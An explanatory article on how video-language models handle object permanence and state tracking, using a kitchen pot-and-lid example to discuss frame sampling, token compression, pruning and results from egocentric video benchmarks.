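# Object permanence and state tracking in video-language models

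## Objects, states and how a video-language model reads a clip

A video-language model is an AI system that takes video frames and a written question as input and answers in text. Developers build these models for video search, sports analysis, assistive devices and household robots. Much of this work requires two abilities that people use without noticing. *Object permanence* means treating an object as still existing somewhere while it is out of sight. *State tracking* means keeping an accurate record of an object's current state by updating it after each observed change. Video-language models have lagged well behind people at both, although the newest ones closed part of the gap during 2026. When a model wrongly answers a question that requires either ability, the error can arise at almost any stage, from recording the video to producing the answer.

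### The pot and the lid

Suppose that in a 20-minute kitchen clip, a cook drops garlic into a pot at 1:00 and puts the lid on at 2:00. At 9:10 the cook lifts the lid for three seconds and puts it back. Nothing else happens to the pot. At the end, someone asks a model three questions: Is there garlic in the pot? Is the lid on now? Did the cook lift the lid after minute five? The right answer to all three is yes, but the first requires knowledge of a hidden object, the second of a current state, and the third of a past event.

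They also depend on very different stretches of footage. The lid is on the pot from 9:13 to the end, almost eleven minutes, so the last frame alone shows whether it is on. The garlic is in view for one minute near the start, and perhaps for an instant when the lid comes up, and after that a model has to remember it. The lift takes three of the clip's 1,200 seconds, and the pot looks the same afterwards as before. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence moment" for a time at which a viewer can still identify the object. A model that answers at the end of the clip must retain what it learned at that moment, and it has only a sparse selection of frames to work from.

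So a model can answer one question correctly and fail the others. One that uses only the final frame can get the lid right but not the garlic. Another might get both right and still miss the lift. *The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) measured something close to this gap between lasting and brief events, by asking Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to count events in 24-second synthetic clips. When each event changed the display lastingly, the model counted up to 12 of them with at least 80% accuracy, provided they came no faster than one per second. When the events were short blinks, it did not reach that accuracy consistently over any range of counts starting from one. The two kinds of clip also differed in appearance, so duration may not explain the whole difference, and a three-second lift lasts longer than a blink. Still, the result fits the intuition that a change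 which stays visible gives a model many chances to detect it.

### Object permanence and its four cases

Object permanence is an idea from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget watched how infants reacted when things disappeared and concluded that, for a young infant, an object out of sight no longer exists. He dated the beginnings of object permanence to about nine months, when infants start pulling away a cloth to reach the toy underneath. Other psychologists objected that younger infants might know where the toy is but be unable to coordinate the two actions needed to reach it.

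Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, measured how long infants looked at an event instead of whether they reached for an object. They showed 21 infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they placed a box behind it. In one event the rising screen hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees, and in the other it swung the full 180 degrees, apparently through the box. Infants who had forgotten the box should have found the shorter swing more interesting because it was new, but the infants looked longer at the full swing. A control experiment with the box beside the screen supported the interpretation that they expected the hidden box to block the screen. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested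 36 infants on variants of the same events and disputed this interpretation, attributing the looking times to preferences for novel and familiar sights. It is at least as hard to infer knowledge from behaviour in machines.

In computer vision, Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, split the problem into four cases, which the garlic can illustrate:

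- **Visible.** At least part of the object is in view, as the garlic is at 1:00.
- **Occluded.** Another object fully blocks the view, as when the cook's arm passes in front of the garlic.
- **Contained.** The object is inside something that covers it and stands still. This is the garlic's situation once the lid is on.
- **Carried.** The container moves and takes the object along. If the cook shifts the closed pot to another burner, the garlic changes place though nobody sees it move.

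Shamsian and colleagues argue that these cases call for two kinds of reasoning. To locate an occluded object, a system can extrapolate from the object's earlier motion. To locate a contained or carried object, the system must switch its attention to the container, which is visible and shows where the object is. They tested this on about 14,000 computer-generated ten-second videos in which a small golden ball gets covered and moved around, and asked several systems to draw a box around the ball in every frame. Scores are the average overlap between the predicted and the true box, where 100 is a perfect match.

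| System | Visible | Occluded | Contained | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule: when the ball disappears, follow the nearest object | 90.1 | 47.0 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| General network (transformer with a recurrent memory) | 90.8 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 28.3 |
| OPNet, built to learn which object to follow | 88.9 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 56.0 |

The general network did well until the container moved. In one example from Shamsian and colleagues, it kept predicting the place where it had last seen the ball. Giving it the exact position of every visible object barely helped, and its score on carried objects stayed at 28. With the same help, OPNet's score rose from 56 to 76. OPNet's errors without that help had come largely from poor detection, whereas the general network had not learned to switch to following the container. OPNet also had to be trained to make this switch. When training supplied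 the ball's position only in frames where the ball was visible, its score on carried objects fell to 27.5. These were small networks that output boxes and had no language, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the four cases are still useful for working out what a test of permanence requires.

### Object states and state tracking

An object's state is a property that can change. *DynaVis*, Newman's Brown University thesis introducing a set of video questions, lists changes of material (raw to cooked), form (whole to sliced) and condition (full to empty). An object's location can also count as a state, such as whether a knife is in the drawer or on the table.

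Tracking a state means applying an update rule repeatedly. If *s*ₜ is the state after change number *t* and *e*ₜ is that change, then *s*ₜ = *u*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ), where *u* is the update rule. The lid is off at the start, on at 2:00, off at 9:10 and on at 9:13. A model that misses both of the last two changes still ends with the correct state, but one that detects the lid coming off and misses its return ends with the wrong state, unless it corrects the error using a later frame.

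A later frame in this clip does correct it, so the lid question is a weak test. In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) include only questions that can't be answered from a single frame or short segment, so a model has to follow events through the whole video. The lid question doesn't meet that standard. It would be a stronger test if the camera turned to the chopping board at 9:14, just after the lid went back on, and stayed there, because the last frame would not show the pot.

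A model can handle object permanence but fail at tracking. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (March 2026), Liu and Lee reported that most models could identify which of several identical cups hid a ball as long as no cup moved, but their accuracy fell sharply after a single swap. Yang and colleagues found that by October GPT-6.1 solved all the shuffled test clips in that benchmark, while the open models they tried stayed close to the accuracy of random guessing.

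### From frames to an answer

Most video-language models share one basic design. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a family of models released with their weights, data and training code. The software first chooses frames from the video. Molmo2 takes two per second, up to a maximum that is normally 128. If the video is too long for that rate, it spaces the frames evenly. It always includes the last frame, which helps with the lid question, but in a 20-minute clip 128 frames are more than nine seconds apart.

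A vision encoder then divides each frame into small patches and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each patch. A connector merges neighbouring vectors and converts them into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives these tokens in one long sequence with the text of the question and produces its answer piece by piece. Its only visual information about the garlic is what these tokens contain.

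Inside the language model, attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a vector called a query and compares it with the key of every token available to it. The better the match, the more of the other token's content, called its value, goes into the result. This lets the model combine the word "garlic" in the question with information from patches of a frame at 1:00. *Spool* (2026), a paper on running these models faster, notes that attention layers keep a separate entry for each earlier token. The model can therefore retrieve a specific detail precisely, but its memory use grows with the length of the video. Some newer models alternate attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress everything so far into a summary of fixed size.

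The context window is the maximum number of text and visual tokens that a model can process at once. Frames outside it do not affect the answer unless another part of the system has stored their content and feeds it back in. To fit a long video into the window, a system must use fewer frames, use fewer tokens per frame, or discard older material.

The model may answer "yes" directly, or it may first write a chain of thought, such as a timed list of everything that happened to the pot, and base its answer on that. Written steps help only if they describe the video accurately. Liu and Lee found that Gemini-3-Pro wrote orderly, logical lists of cup movements, but some of the movements had never happened.

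Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone what information it had encoded before answering, so they use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations. They run many clips with known contents through the network, record the activations at one point, and train the classifier to predict, say, where a ball is. They then test it on new clips. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it.

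Probes can also locate the step where information appears or is lost. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) used them inside one attention layer of a model that was learning to follow a ball. A probe read the ball's last position correctly in 37% of test games at the layer's input and in 83% after the attention step, so the layer was fetching the position from earlier tokens. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that information was lost in V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict hidden parts of a video. A probe could read the contents of a closed box from the encoder's output with at least 91% accuracy for three and a half seconds. But half a second after the box closed, the same probe detected the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

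### What "context amnesia" covers

When a model answers as if an earlier part of a video had not happened, people sometimes call it context amnesia. The term is informal, has no settled technical meaning, and comes from discussions of chatbots. AntiPattern's *Context Amnesia*, an entry in a catalogue of design faults, applies it to an assistant that fails to recall earlier turns of a conversation. JSS AI Labs, which sells memory software, uses it in *What is Context Amnesia?* for systems that treat every conversation as an isolated event. Video researchers use similar language. For example, *Light-Omni* (2026) describes models with finite context windows as "essentially amnesiacs".

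For video, the label groups together at least four different failures. For example, the model might deny that the cook lifted the lid after minute five, or it might get the lid's resulting state wrong.

1. **The model never received the action.** No sampled frame falls between 9:10 and 9:13.
2. **The model received the action and did not recognise it.** A frame shows the lid in the cook's hand, and the model takes the scene for stirring.
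3. **The model recognised the action and failed to combine it with other changes.** It registers that the lid came off and went back on, and still concludes that the pot is open.
4. **The model knew and later lost it.** Asked at 9:15, it reports the lift. Asked at 20:00, it denies it.

Only the last of these is forgetting in the ordinary sense, and a wrong answer at the end of a long video is not enough to establish it. *Seeing the Scene Matters* reports a sharp drop in accuracy on questions about whole scenes in long videos and interprets this as a sign of "significant forgetting of long-range context". But accuracy could equally drop because the model never recognised the events. Asking the same question right after the event would help distinguish the two explanations.

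Yu and colleagues repeated every frame of five-second synthetic clips five times, so that even sparse sampling caught every event. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose only from 51.4 to 53.6, so missed frames were evidently a minor problem in these clips. Always choosing the most frequent answer would score 39.2. Next they replaced the video of a few simple tasks, such as a rolling die, with a written account of each visible step. Leading models then solved the tasks perfectly, though with video they did no better than guessing once clips ran past ten seconds. People who read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning on questions it had failed traced more than half of the failures to misidentified events. Other failures came from confusing similar-looking objects, and relatively few from updating the state wrongly. These results suggest that recognition was the main weakness in June 2026, at least for short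 clips dense with events. Sampling and memory could cause far more errors in a 20-minute video with one three-second lift.

Evidence can also pass through all four stages without affecting the answer. *See, Think, Use* (2026), which works mainly with still images, distinguishes a failure to use what a model saw from failures to see and to reason. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) showed how strongly a question's wording can reduce the influence of the video. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-word probabilities for a real video and for a blank screen. With a neutral question, the two differed by 4.27 on a standard measure that is zero for identical predictions. When the question included the steps of a recipe, the difference fell to 0.48. A model might likewise answer yes about the garlic because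 recipes of that sort contain garlic, and a model that always answers yes would get all three pot questions right. To rule this out, a tester needs to ask the same question about a matching clip in which the cook leaves out the garlic.

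## How a brief action disappears in frame sampling and compression

To save computation, a video-language system drops most of a video's frames before the rest reach the language model. It may also shrink the frames it keeps, merge neighbouring ones and discard some of the visual tokens. A brief action, such as a three-second lift of a lid, can be lost at any of these steps, and later reasoning can't recover it.

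### How many frames a model receives

Developers set a frame rate, a maximum number of frames, or both. Google's Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, and Google's documentation warns that fast action may lose detail at that rate. A context window of a million tokens holds up to three hours of such video. The open model Qwen3-VL samples two frames per second by default, according to *Beyond Description* (2025), a test of fine-grained action understanding. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives its context window as 256,000 tokens, which limits the number of frames it can take from a long video. When *NEST* (2026) requested one frame per second from whole films, the software cut the selection to 768 frames, about one every eight seconds. Molmo2 usually takes at most 128 frames.

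Researchers often set their own frame limits to save computing power, so a model's default settings may not apply in a particular test. *VideoNet* (2026) allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 up to 256 frames per video, whereas *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allowed it 50. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) gave InternVL3.5, another open model, 32. A score on brief events therefore means little unless the frame limit is also known.

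### The odds of catching the lid

Suppose a system takes 64 evenly spaced frames from the 20-minute kitchen clip, or one every 1,200 / 64 = 18.75 seconds. If the timing of the lift is independent of the frame times, the chance that a frame falls within the three-second lift is 3 / 18.75 = 0.16. In general, for an action that lasts *D* seconds and frames *S* seconds apart, the chance is *D*/*S* when *D* is less than *S*, and 1 otherwise.

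In any one clip, the result depends on programming details unrelated to the model's ability. The lift runs from second 550 to second 553. Software that takes the first frame of each 18.75-second stretch gets frames at 543.75 and 562.5 seconds and misses the lift. Software that takes the middle frame of each stretch misses it by an eighth of a second. If the 64 frames include the first and last frames of the clip, one falls at 552.4 seconds and shows the lid in the cook's hand. But 128 frames spread the same way miss the lift, with the nearest at 548.0 and 557.5 seconds. A single question of this kind is therefore a poor test of a model with a small frame budget.

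More frames cost more tokens. Google's *Media resolution*, another page of its documentation, gives 70 tokens per video frame as the default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, which leads to these figures for the kitchen clip:

| Frames | Seconds between frames | Chance of catching the lift | Visual tokens at 70 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.5 | 0.08 | 2,240 |
| 64 | 18.75 | 0.16 | 4,480 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 0.32 | 8,960 |
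| 256 | 4.7 | 0.64 | 17,920 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 1 | 28,000 |
| 1,200 | 1.0 | 1 | 84,000 |

At Gemini's default rate, about three frames show the lift, and the clip uses 84,000 visual tokens, plus 30,000 for the sound. At the high-resolution setting, which Google recommends for small details, each frame uses 280 tokens and the clip uses 336,000. Either fits in a million-token window. Smaller models can fit far fewer frames. InternVL3.5-2B uses 256 tokens per frame, and *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) calculates that the model's window holds at most 158 frames.

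Even when the frames fit in the context window, processing them takes a lot of computation. An attention layer compares tokens with one another, so part of its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Going from 64 frames to 1,200 multiplies the visual tokens by almost 19 and this part of the computation by about 350.

### Lasting changes and undone changes

If the cook had taken the lid off at 9:10 and left it off, about 35 of the 64 frames would show an open pot. No frame would show anyone lifting the lid, but a model could infer that someone lifted it between two particular frames. Because the cook put the lid back, the frames before and after look the same as they would if the cook had never touched the pot, so a correct "yes" is a guess.

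Some actions leave a trace even after they are undone. Liu and colleagues had to look for such traces when they built Moment-Video, a set of 1,000 clips with questions that depend on brief events. In one clip from a video game, a character throws three projectiles and the ammunition counter drops from 30 to 27. A viewer who missed the throws could still work out how many there were from the counter, so the researchers masked it. Similarly, a wet spoon on a kitchen worktop might show that someone had stirred something.

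The events in these clips are much shorter than the lift. Liu and colleagues timed 609 of them and found a median duration of 0.54 seconds, so sampling one frame per second has about an even chance of capturing a typical event. A frame that captures an event may still not show which way something moved or how often. Reviewers who looked at the sampled frames found adequate evidence of 42–44% of the events at one frame per second and 90–97% at eight.

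### Keeping identical objects apart

Frames also have to be close together when a question depends on which of several identical objects is which. For example, if a cook slides two identical closed pots around the worktop and only one contains garlic, a model has to track the pots between frames to know which one it is. Liu and Lee built their shell-game clips so that each object moves less than half the smallest gap between objects from one frame to the next.

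Suppose two pots start at least Δ apart and each moves at most *d* between frames. Each pot's new position is then at most *d* from its old one, while the other pot's new position is at least Δ − *d* from that old position. Matching each pot to the nearest position in the next frame is therefore safe if *d* < Δ − *d*, or 2*d* < Δ. If the pots are 30 centimetres apart, each must move less than 15 centimetres between frames. At 64 frames for the whole clip, that limits them to less than 0.8 centimetres per second.

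Liu and Lee liken this continuity condition to the Nyquist criterion from the sampling theorem, which guarantees that a signal with no frequency above *f* can be reconstructed exactly from samples taken more than 2*f* times per second. With slower sampling, a fast oscillation can look like a slow one, which is why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. Similarly, when frames are sparse, two pots can swap places and appear not to have moved. But the continuity condition depends on the gap between objects as well as their speed, so a crowded worktop needs more frames. Meeting the condition also establishes only which pot is which, not the path each one took, and it is unnecessary if one pot has a visible scratch.

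Each swap in the shell-game clips lasts two seconds, so one frame per second is just enough to capture it. Yet most models guessed in March 2026, and sparse sampling does not readily explain that.

### Shrinking, merging and pruning

Even when a sampled frame captures a brief action, such as lifting a lid, compression can remove the detail before it reaches the language model. Under a fixed token budget, each extra frame leaves fewer tokens for the others. In one setting, *TimeLens* (2025) allowed Qwen2.5-VL 14,336 tokens for a whole video at two frames per second. For a 110-second video, that permits frames of about 320 by 320 pixels. For a 20-minute video, the same budget would leave about 12 tokens for every two frames, hardly enough to distinguish a raised lid from a ladle. *MEDit-Bench* made a similar trade-off for GPT-5 by packing four frames into one image for videos longer than 80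 seconds.

Qwen3-VL then merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token. Qwen2.5-VL also merges every two consecutive frames before they reach the language model, so a frame with the lid on and a frame with the lid off can end up in the same tokens. The encoder can learn to represent the change in those tokens, but the language model no longer has two separate frames to compare.

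Pruning removes tokens altogether. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Temporal pruning compares each patch with the patch in the same place in the next frame and drops it if the two are nearly identical. This should keep the patches that show the lid, since the lid moves while the worktop stays the same. Spatial pruning keeps the patches in each frame that receive the most attention inside the vision encoder. However, some patches of empty background receive a lot of attention in every frame, so they are kept in place of informative ones.

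The researchers tested four pruning methods on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an older open model, with 32 frames per video. They kept 10% of the visual tokens, or about 20 per frame, and measured how much of its unpruned performance the model lost.

| Pruning method | Type | Loss on multiple-choice tests | Loss on fine-grained tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoliTom | temporal and spatial | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| PruneVid | temporal and spatial | 3.2% | 9.2% |
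| FastVid | spatial | 5.1% | 15.7% |
| VisionZip | spatial | 7.4% | 16.8% |

Losses were two to three times as large on the fine-grained tests, which cover skills such as identifying the order of actions and whether a described event occurred. When Kim and colleagues gave lower scores to patches that attract attention in every frame, VisionZip's loss on these tests fell to 6.9%. None of the tests isolates events as short as the lift, so they probably understate the risk of losing it.

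Headline figures for compression can mislead. *Unified Spatiotemporal Token Compression for Video-LLMs at Ultra-Low Retention* (2026) reports about 89.5% of baseline performance with only 2% of the tokens, but mostly on multiple-choice tests, which a model can often answer from the general scene.

The discarded tokens can contain the information needed to answer a question about timing. *From Overhead to Memory* (2026) measured how well a model marks the start and end of an event, scored by the overlap between the predicted and true time spans. With 12.5% of the tokens kept, one pruning method scored 35.6 on the Charades-STA test. The score rose to 51.4 when the language model could process the other tokens once before the system deleted them.

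### Whether more frames help

Sampling is not the only problem, since models still miss most questions at higher frame rates. Liu and colleagues tested several rates on the Moment-Video clips, most of which last less than 20 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, then did slightly worse at eight and sixteen than at five. Qwen3.5-27B rose only from 24.1% at one frame per second to 25.7% at sixteen. People who watched a sample of the clips got 84% right. The study dates from June 2026, with later revisions, and its 34 models do not include Gemini 4 or GPT-6.

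The effect of sampling is clearest in GPT-5.4's results. At one frame per second, reviewers judged that the model's frames contained enough evidence to answer 65 of 300 questions. At eight frames per second, that number rose to 253, and overall accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. At both rates, however, the model correctly answered only 36–39% of the questions for which it had enough evidence.

Four open models did worse. At eight frames per second, they had enough evidence for 278 to 291 of the 300 questions and answered 21–32% of those correctly. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, because Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy was still 16%, down from 31%, when the researchers removed every frame that showed the critical event.

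In other studies from 2025 and 2026, more frames also helped only up to a point. *Beyond Description* raised the sampling rate to eight frames per second for Gemini 2.5 Pro and sixteen for Qwen3-VL-8B, with marginal gains on questions about fine-grained actions. *GroundVTS* (2026) found that adding frames first improved and then worsened InternVL3.5's ability to locate events. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), older models performed best at five frames per second and got worse at fifteen and above.

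The steepest drop in scores from adding frames appears in *LazySloth* (2026), which used clips of a few seconds that fit entirely into the context window. On one set of clips, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.0% at one frame per second and 11.5% when it received every frame. Gemma 4 E4B, a newer small model, scored about the same in both conditions. The usual explanation is that redundant tokens draw attention away from the useful ones. Models may also perform poorly on dense frames because their training rarely included them, and these experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

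Some information exists only at high frame rates. *Time Blindness* (2025) used clips whose content is visible only through motion. Three people identified about 95% of the content at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59% at ten and none at one. Four models, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every rate, so the additional frames did not help them.

### Choosing frames by the question

A system that can use only a few frames can also choose ones that look relevant to the question. A typical selector uses a separate model to score how well each frame matches the question's wording, then keeps high-scoring frames while trying to cover the whole video. When *LDDR* (2026) limited Qwen3-VL-8B to eight frames, most such selectors beat uniform sampling on general video tests.

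The advantage disappeared for brief events. Liu and colleagues compared uniform sampling with two selectors, AKS and A.I.R., at 64 frames per clip. Uniform sampling caught 582 of the 609 timed events, AKS caught 567, and A.I.R. caught at most 562. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less in either direction. A likely reason is that a question like "Did the cook lift the lid?" matches nearly every frame that shows the pot, so the scores barely distinguish the one moment when the lid is in the air.

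Gemini's newer "agentic" mode lets the model choose which parts of the timeline to inspect, adjust the frame rate and resolution, and look again if necessary. TechDevNotes (2026), which logs changes to the documentation, recorded the mode on 1 September. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and about 7% higher quality. It recommends the mode for long videos, but still recommends the fixed rate when every frame matters. To find the lift, the model would have to search almost 15 minutes of near-identical footage, and if it skims, it can miss the lift just as uniform sampling does.

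### What longer contexts solved

In 2024, the small number of sampled frames looked like the central obstacle. In *Continuous Perception Benchmark*, Wang, Weng and Yeung-Levy (2024) designed a task that a model could not solve from a few key frames. A camera moves through a simulated room with objects on tables, and the model has to count all objects of one kind. Every model they tested struggled, and they called for systems that process video continuously, as people do.

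Most developers instead kept sampling frames and enlarged the context. *LongVILA* (2024) extended a model from 8 frames to 2,048. The test hid unrelated pictures in a long video and asked the model about them. The model answered with 99.8% accuracy across 6,000 frames, while a 32-frame version failed beyond 32 frames. Qwen3-VL later reached 100% on a similar test with videos of up to 30 minutes at one frame per second, and 99.5% at about two hours.

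*Factorized Context Attention* replaced one frame of a long video with a picture, counting only pictures that the model could interpret when shown alone. InternVL3.5-2B always sampled 144 frames, and its accuracy fell by about 17 points as the video grew from 144 frames to 2,025. Qwen3-VL-2B shrank its frames so that it could read up to 1,024 of them, and its accuracy fell less steeply.

Longer contexts can solve the loss in sampling, at least for an action of three seconds. But a picture hidden in a video is probably easier to find than a raised lid, because it looks nothing like the footage around it, while the lid looks much like the rest of the kitchen. A model that can take in more frames may not use them well. LongVA, an early long-context model, also did well at finding hidden pictures, but *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding* (2025) reports that its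 accuracy on a general test of long videos fell once it received more than 64 frames. A model can also lose information after it has entered the context.

Liu and colleagues came close to directly testing whether models fail because frame sampling misses the action. For 43 questions, they gave the models every frame of the original clip, so nothing could fall between samples. Gemma 4 31B answered 13 correctly, Qwen3.6-27B 9 and InternVL3.5-30B 5.

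## Recognising states and actions in kitchen and assembly video

A model that receives a frame of the cook holding the lid must still identify the object (the lid of this pot, not of the pan beside it), its state (off the pot) and the action changing that state (lifting). One frame may not be enough to identify the action, because a lid ten centimetres above a pot looks the same whether the cook is lifting or lowering it. A mistake about any of the three can produce a wrong answer even when sampling and compression have lost nothing.

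Most tests of these skills use egocentric video, filmed by a camera worn by the person doing the task. The camera gives a close view of the hands and what they touch, but the hands often cover the object, the view swings with the head, and things constantly leave the frame.

### The household tests and their scores

*HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests. For at least three days, nine people wore camera glasses whenever they were in their own kitchens, recording 41 hours of unscripted footage in 156 videos. The participants then described everything they had done, and annotators marked when and where each object moved. The researchers used these records to generate 26,650 five-option questions of 30 types. One type is about how many times the person opened or closed a particular drawer or cupboard, and another is about an object's route, such as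 from the fridge to the sink to the microwave.

*Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues, 2026) uses videos from HD-EPIC but has 1,160 harder questions, written by hand. *EOC-Bench* (Yuan, Dang and colleagues, 2025) contains 656 videos of kitchens, other rooms and toy assembly, with 3,277 questions about the past, present or future of particular objects. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,400 clips and 8,000 questions, many about things that never happened. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covers furniture assembly, with questions about which parts connect, when, in what order, and which part is which later in the video.

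| Test | Chance level | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-EPIC | 20% | 90.3% | 37.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| EOC-Bench | 24.9% | 94.6% | 61.8% (GPT-4o) |
| EgoIllusion, state-change questions only | 50% | 91.1% | 61.9% (LLaVA-NeXT) |
| Flat-Pack Bench, sample of 186 questions | 25% or slightly more | 98.9% | 45.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the better of two) |
| Minerva-Ego | 20% | 91.8% | 40.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

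The human scores depend on who takes the test. The 98.9% for furniture comes from participants the researchers recruited in-house. Chetan and colleagues also gave the same 186 questions to people on the paid survey site Prolific and took a majority vote of three to five answers. That score was 72.6%, and all the voters agreed on only 28% of the questions. For the full test, *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*, a news item from the radio station 101.5 The Fox, gives over 94% for people and about 41% for the best of two dozen AI systems, which included GPT-5.

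Developers have since replaced every model in the table, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. They are more useful for comparing kinds of question and showing what mistakes the models made.

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers similar scenes but measures a wider set of skills. It uses egocentric clips of 10 to 30 seconds from kitchens, households, shops, restaurants and warehouses. An AI agent has to work out which item a simulated user means, look up facts about it and update a database. The best of eight agents completed 35% of the tasks. An agent can fail through poor tool use or a misunderstood request, so this figure does not show how well the agents recognise objects and states.

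### Which object

A verbal description is often not enough to single out an object in a kitchen. Yuan and colleagues point out that "the spoon" is ambiguous in a drawer full of spoons, and that "the leftmost bowl" stops being useful once someone rearranges the bowls. They therefore mark the object in the last frame with a point, a box or a coloured outline. The model still has to find the same object in earlier frames, where it may be elsewhere, half hidden or next to a similar one.

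GPT-4o did worse on questions about the past (54.9%) than on questions about the present (67.3%). It did especially badly on questions about how relations between objects had changed, scoring 46.6% compared with 94.7% for people. People struggled with questions about the past only when they had to give exact times and durations, where they scored 74.3%.

Part of the difficulty was that the model did not know when each frame was taken. Given 32 frames without timestamps, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.8% on questions about the past. When Yuan and colleagues put a text timestamp before each frame, its score rose to 47.9%. On questions about where an object had been, it rose from 34.4% to 65.1%. The timestamps contained no information about the objects, so the model had evidently extracted more from the frames than its first score reflected.

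In HD-EPIC, questions about an object's route identify the object by a bounding box at a given time. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right route 18.0% of the time, slightly below chance, but scored 31.2% when given only the question and the options. The video may have lowered its score because of how Perrett and colleagues built the wrong options, which used places that other objects in the same video had moved between. A model that follows the wrong object in the video can find that object's route among the options and choose it, an error it can't make without the video.

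Furniture assembly also involves parts that look alike, such as four identical table legs. Chetan and colleagues show a model two images from one assembly video, with the parts numbered differently in each, and ask it to match them. The images are 141 seconds apart on average. On the matching questions in the sample of 186, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 48.8% and InternVL3-78B 41.7%, compared with 97.6% for the in-house participants and 65.5% for those from Prolific.

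### Which state

The simplest way to test whether a model can recognise a state is to remove the video altogether. Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, selected 404 pairs of still images from egocentric footage. The images in each pair show the same object in two states, such as a slightly open door and a fully open one. A model has to complete three tasks:

- For each image on its own, choose which of two descriptions fits.
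- For each description, choose which of the two images fits.
- Given both images, choose which of four descriptions fits the change between them.

That makes five answers per pair, and a model gets credit only if all five are right. Random guessing would get 1.56% of pairs right (0.5⁴ × 0.25). The best model, GPT-4o, scored 10.9%, and most of the open models were near or below chance.

Such strict scoring makes moderate ability look like almost none. If errors were independent, a model that got each answer right 64% of the time would get all five right in about 11% of pairs. On the separate tasks, GPT-4o scored 64.1% for choosing descriptions and 71.5% for choosing images, where guessing gives 50%. These scores are still low for a task that involves no motion, memory or frame sampling. GPT-4o got all five answers right for 15.8% of pairs with a significant difference, but for only 3.2% of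 pairs with a slight one. It also did better on positions, such as open and closed, than on functional states, such as a light being on or off.

When models failed, they usually gave the same answer for both images, for example "open" for both the open and the closed cabinet. Ukai and colleagues examined this pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B using the probabilities the model gave each answer. They required different answers for the two images and assigned "open" to whichever image made that answer more probable. Both answers were then right in 73.8% of cases, compared with 18.3% when the model chose its own answers. Guessing under this rule would succeed half the time, so the improvement is smaller than it looks, but it suggests that the model often detected a difference that its answers didn't reflect. The options had letters, and models tended to repeat a letter, so some of these errors may come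 from a preference for "A" or "B" rather than from difficulty recognising the object's state.

In assembly video, the most important state is whether two parts are connected. Chetan and colleagues tested this on single images with two Qwen2.5-VL models and two wordings of the question. Accuracy was 59–64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised 76–84% of the unconnected pairs but only 33–53% of the connected ones. In the full test, parts that merely touch do not count as connected unless they are in their final position, which makes the judgement harder. A model also has to know which furniture leg it is looking at. Using separate specialised models for tracking and contact detection did not help in *Flat-Pack Bench*, because those models struggled with furniture too.

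Answering a question about an object's state in a video can require combining actions as well as recognising the state. In EgoIllusion, annotators looked for actions that restored an object's original state, such as opening a fridge and closing it again, and for actions that left it changed, such as taking something out and not putting it back. They then wrote yes/no questions, such as whether the person put down a blender jar after picking it up. GPT-4o answered 58.4% of these correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56.5%. These scores do not distinguish between errors from missed frames, from recognition and from combining the two actions.

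Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with only the last frame of each video, then with 32 frames including it. The extra frames raised its score from 60.2% to 67.3% on questions about the present and from 36.8% to 54.9% on questions about the past. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained about one point on the present and 18 on the past. Much of both models' performance on questions about an object's present state therefore came from a single frame.

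### Which action

HD-EPIC includes short clips that contain one to three actions, and a model has to choose the description that fits. The wrong descriptions share at least one verb and one noun with the right one, so recognising a knife in the picture is not enough. LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model whose training included egocentric video, did best with 58.6%, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro with 49.3%. LLaVA-Video's score fell to 41.4% when it had to choose between different ways the person might have carried out the same action, such as opening a bottle by flicking its lid up with the right hand.

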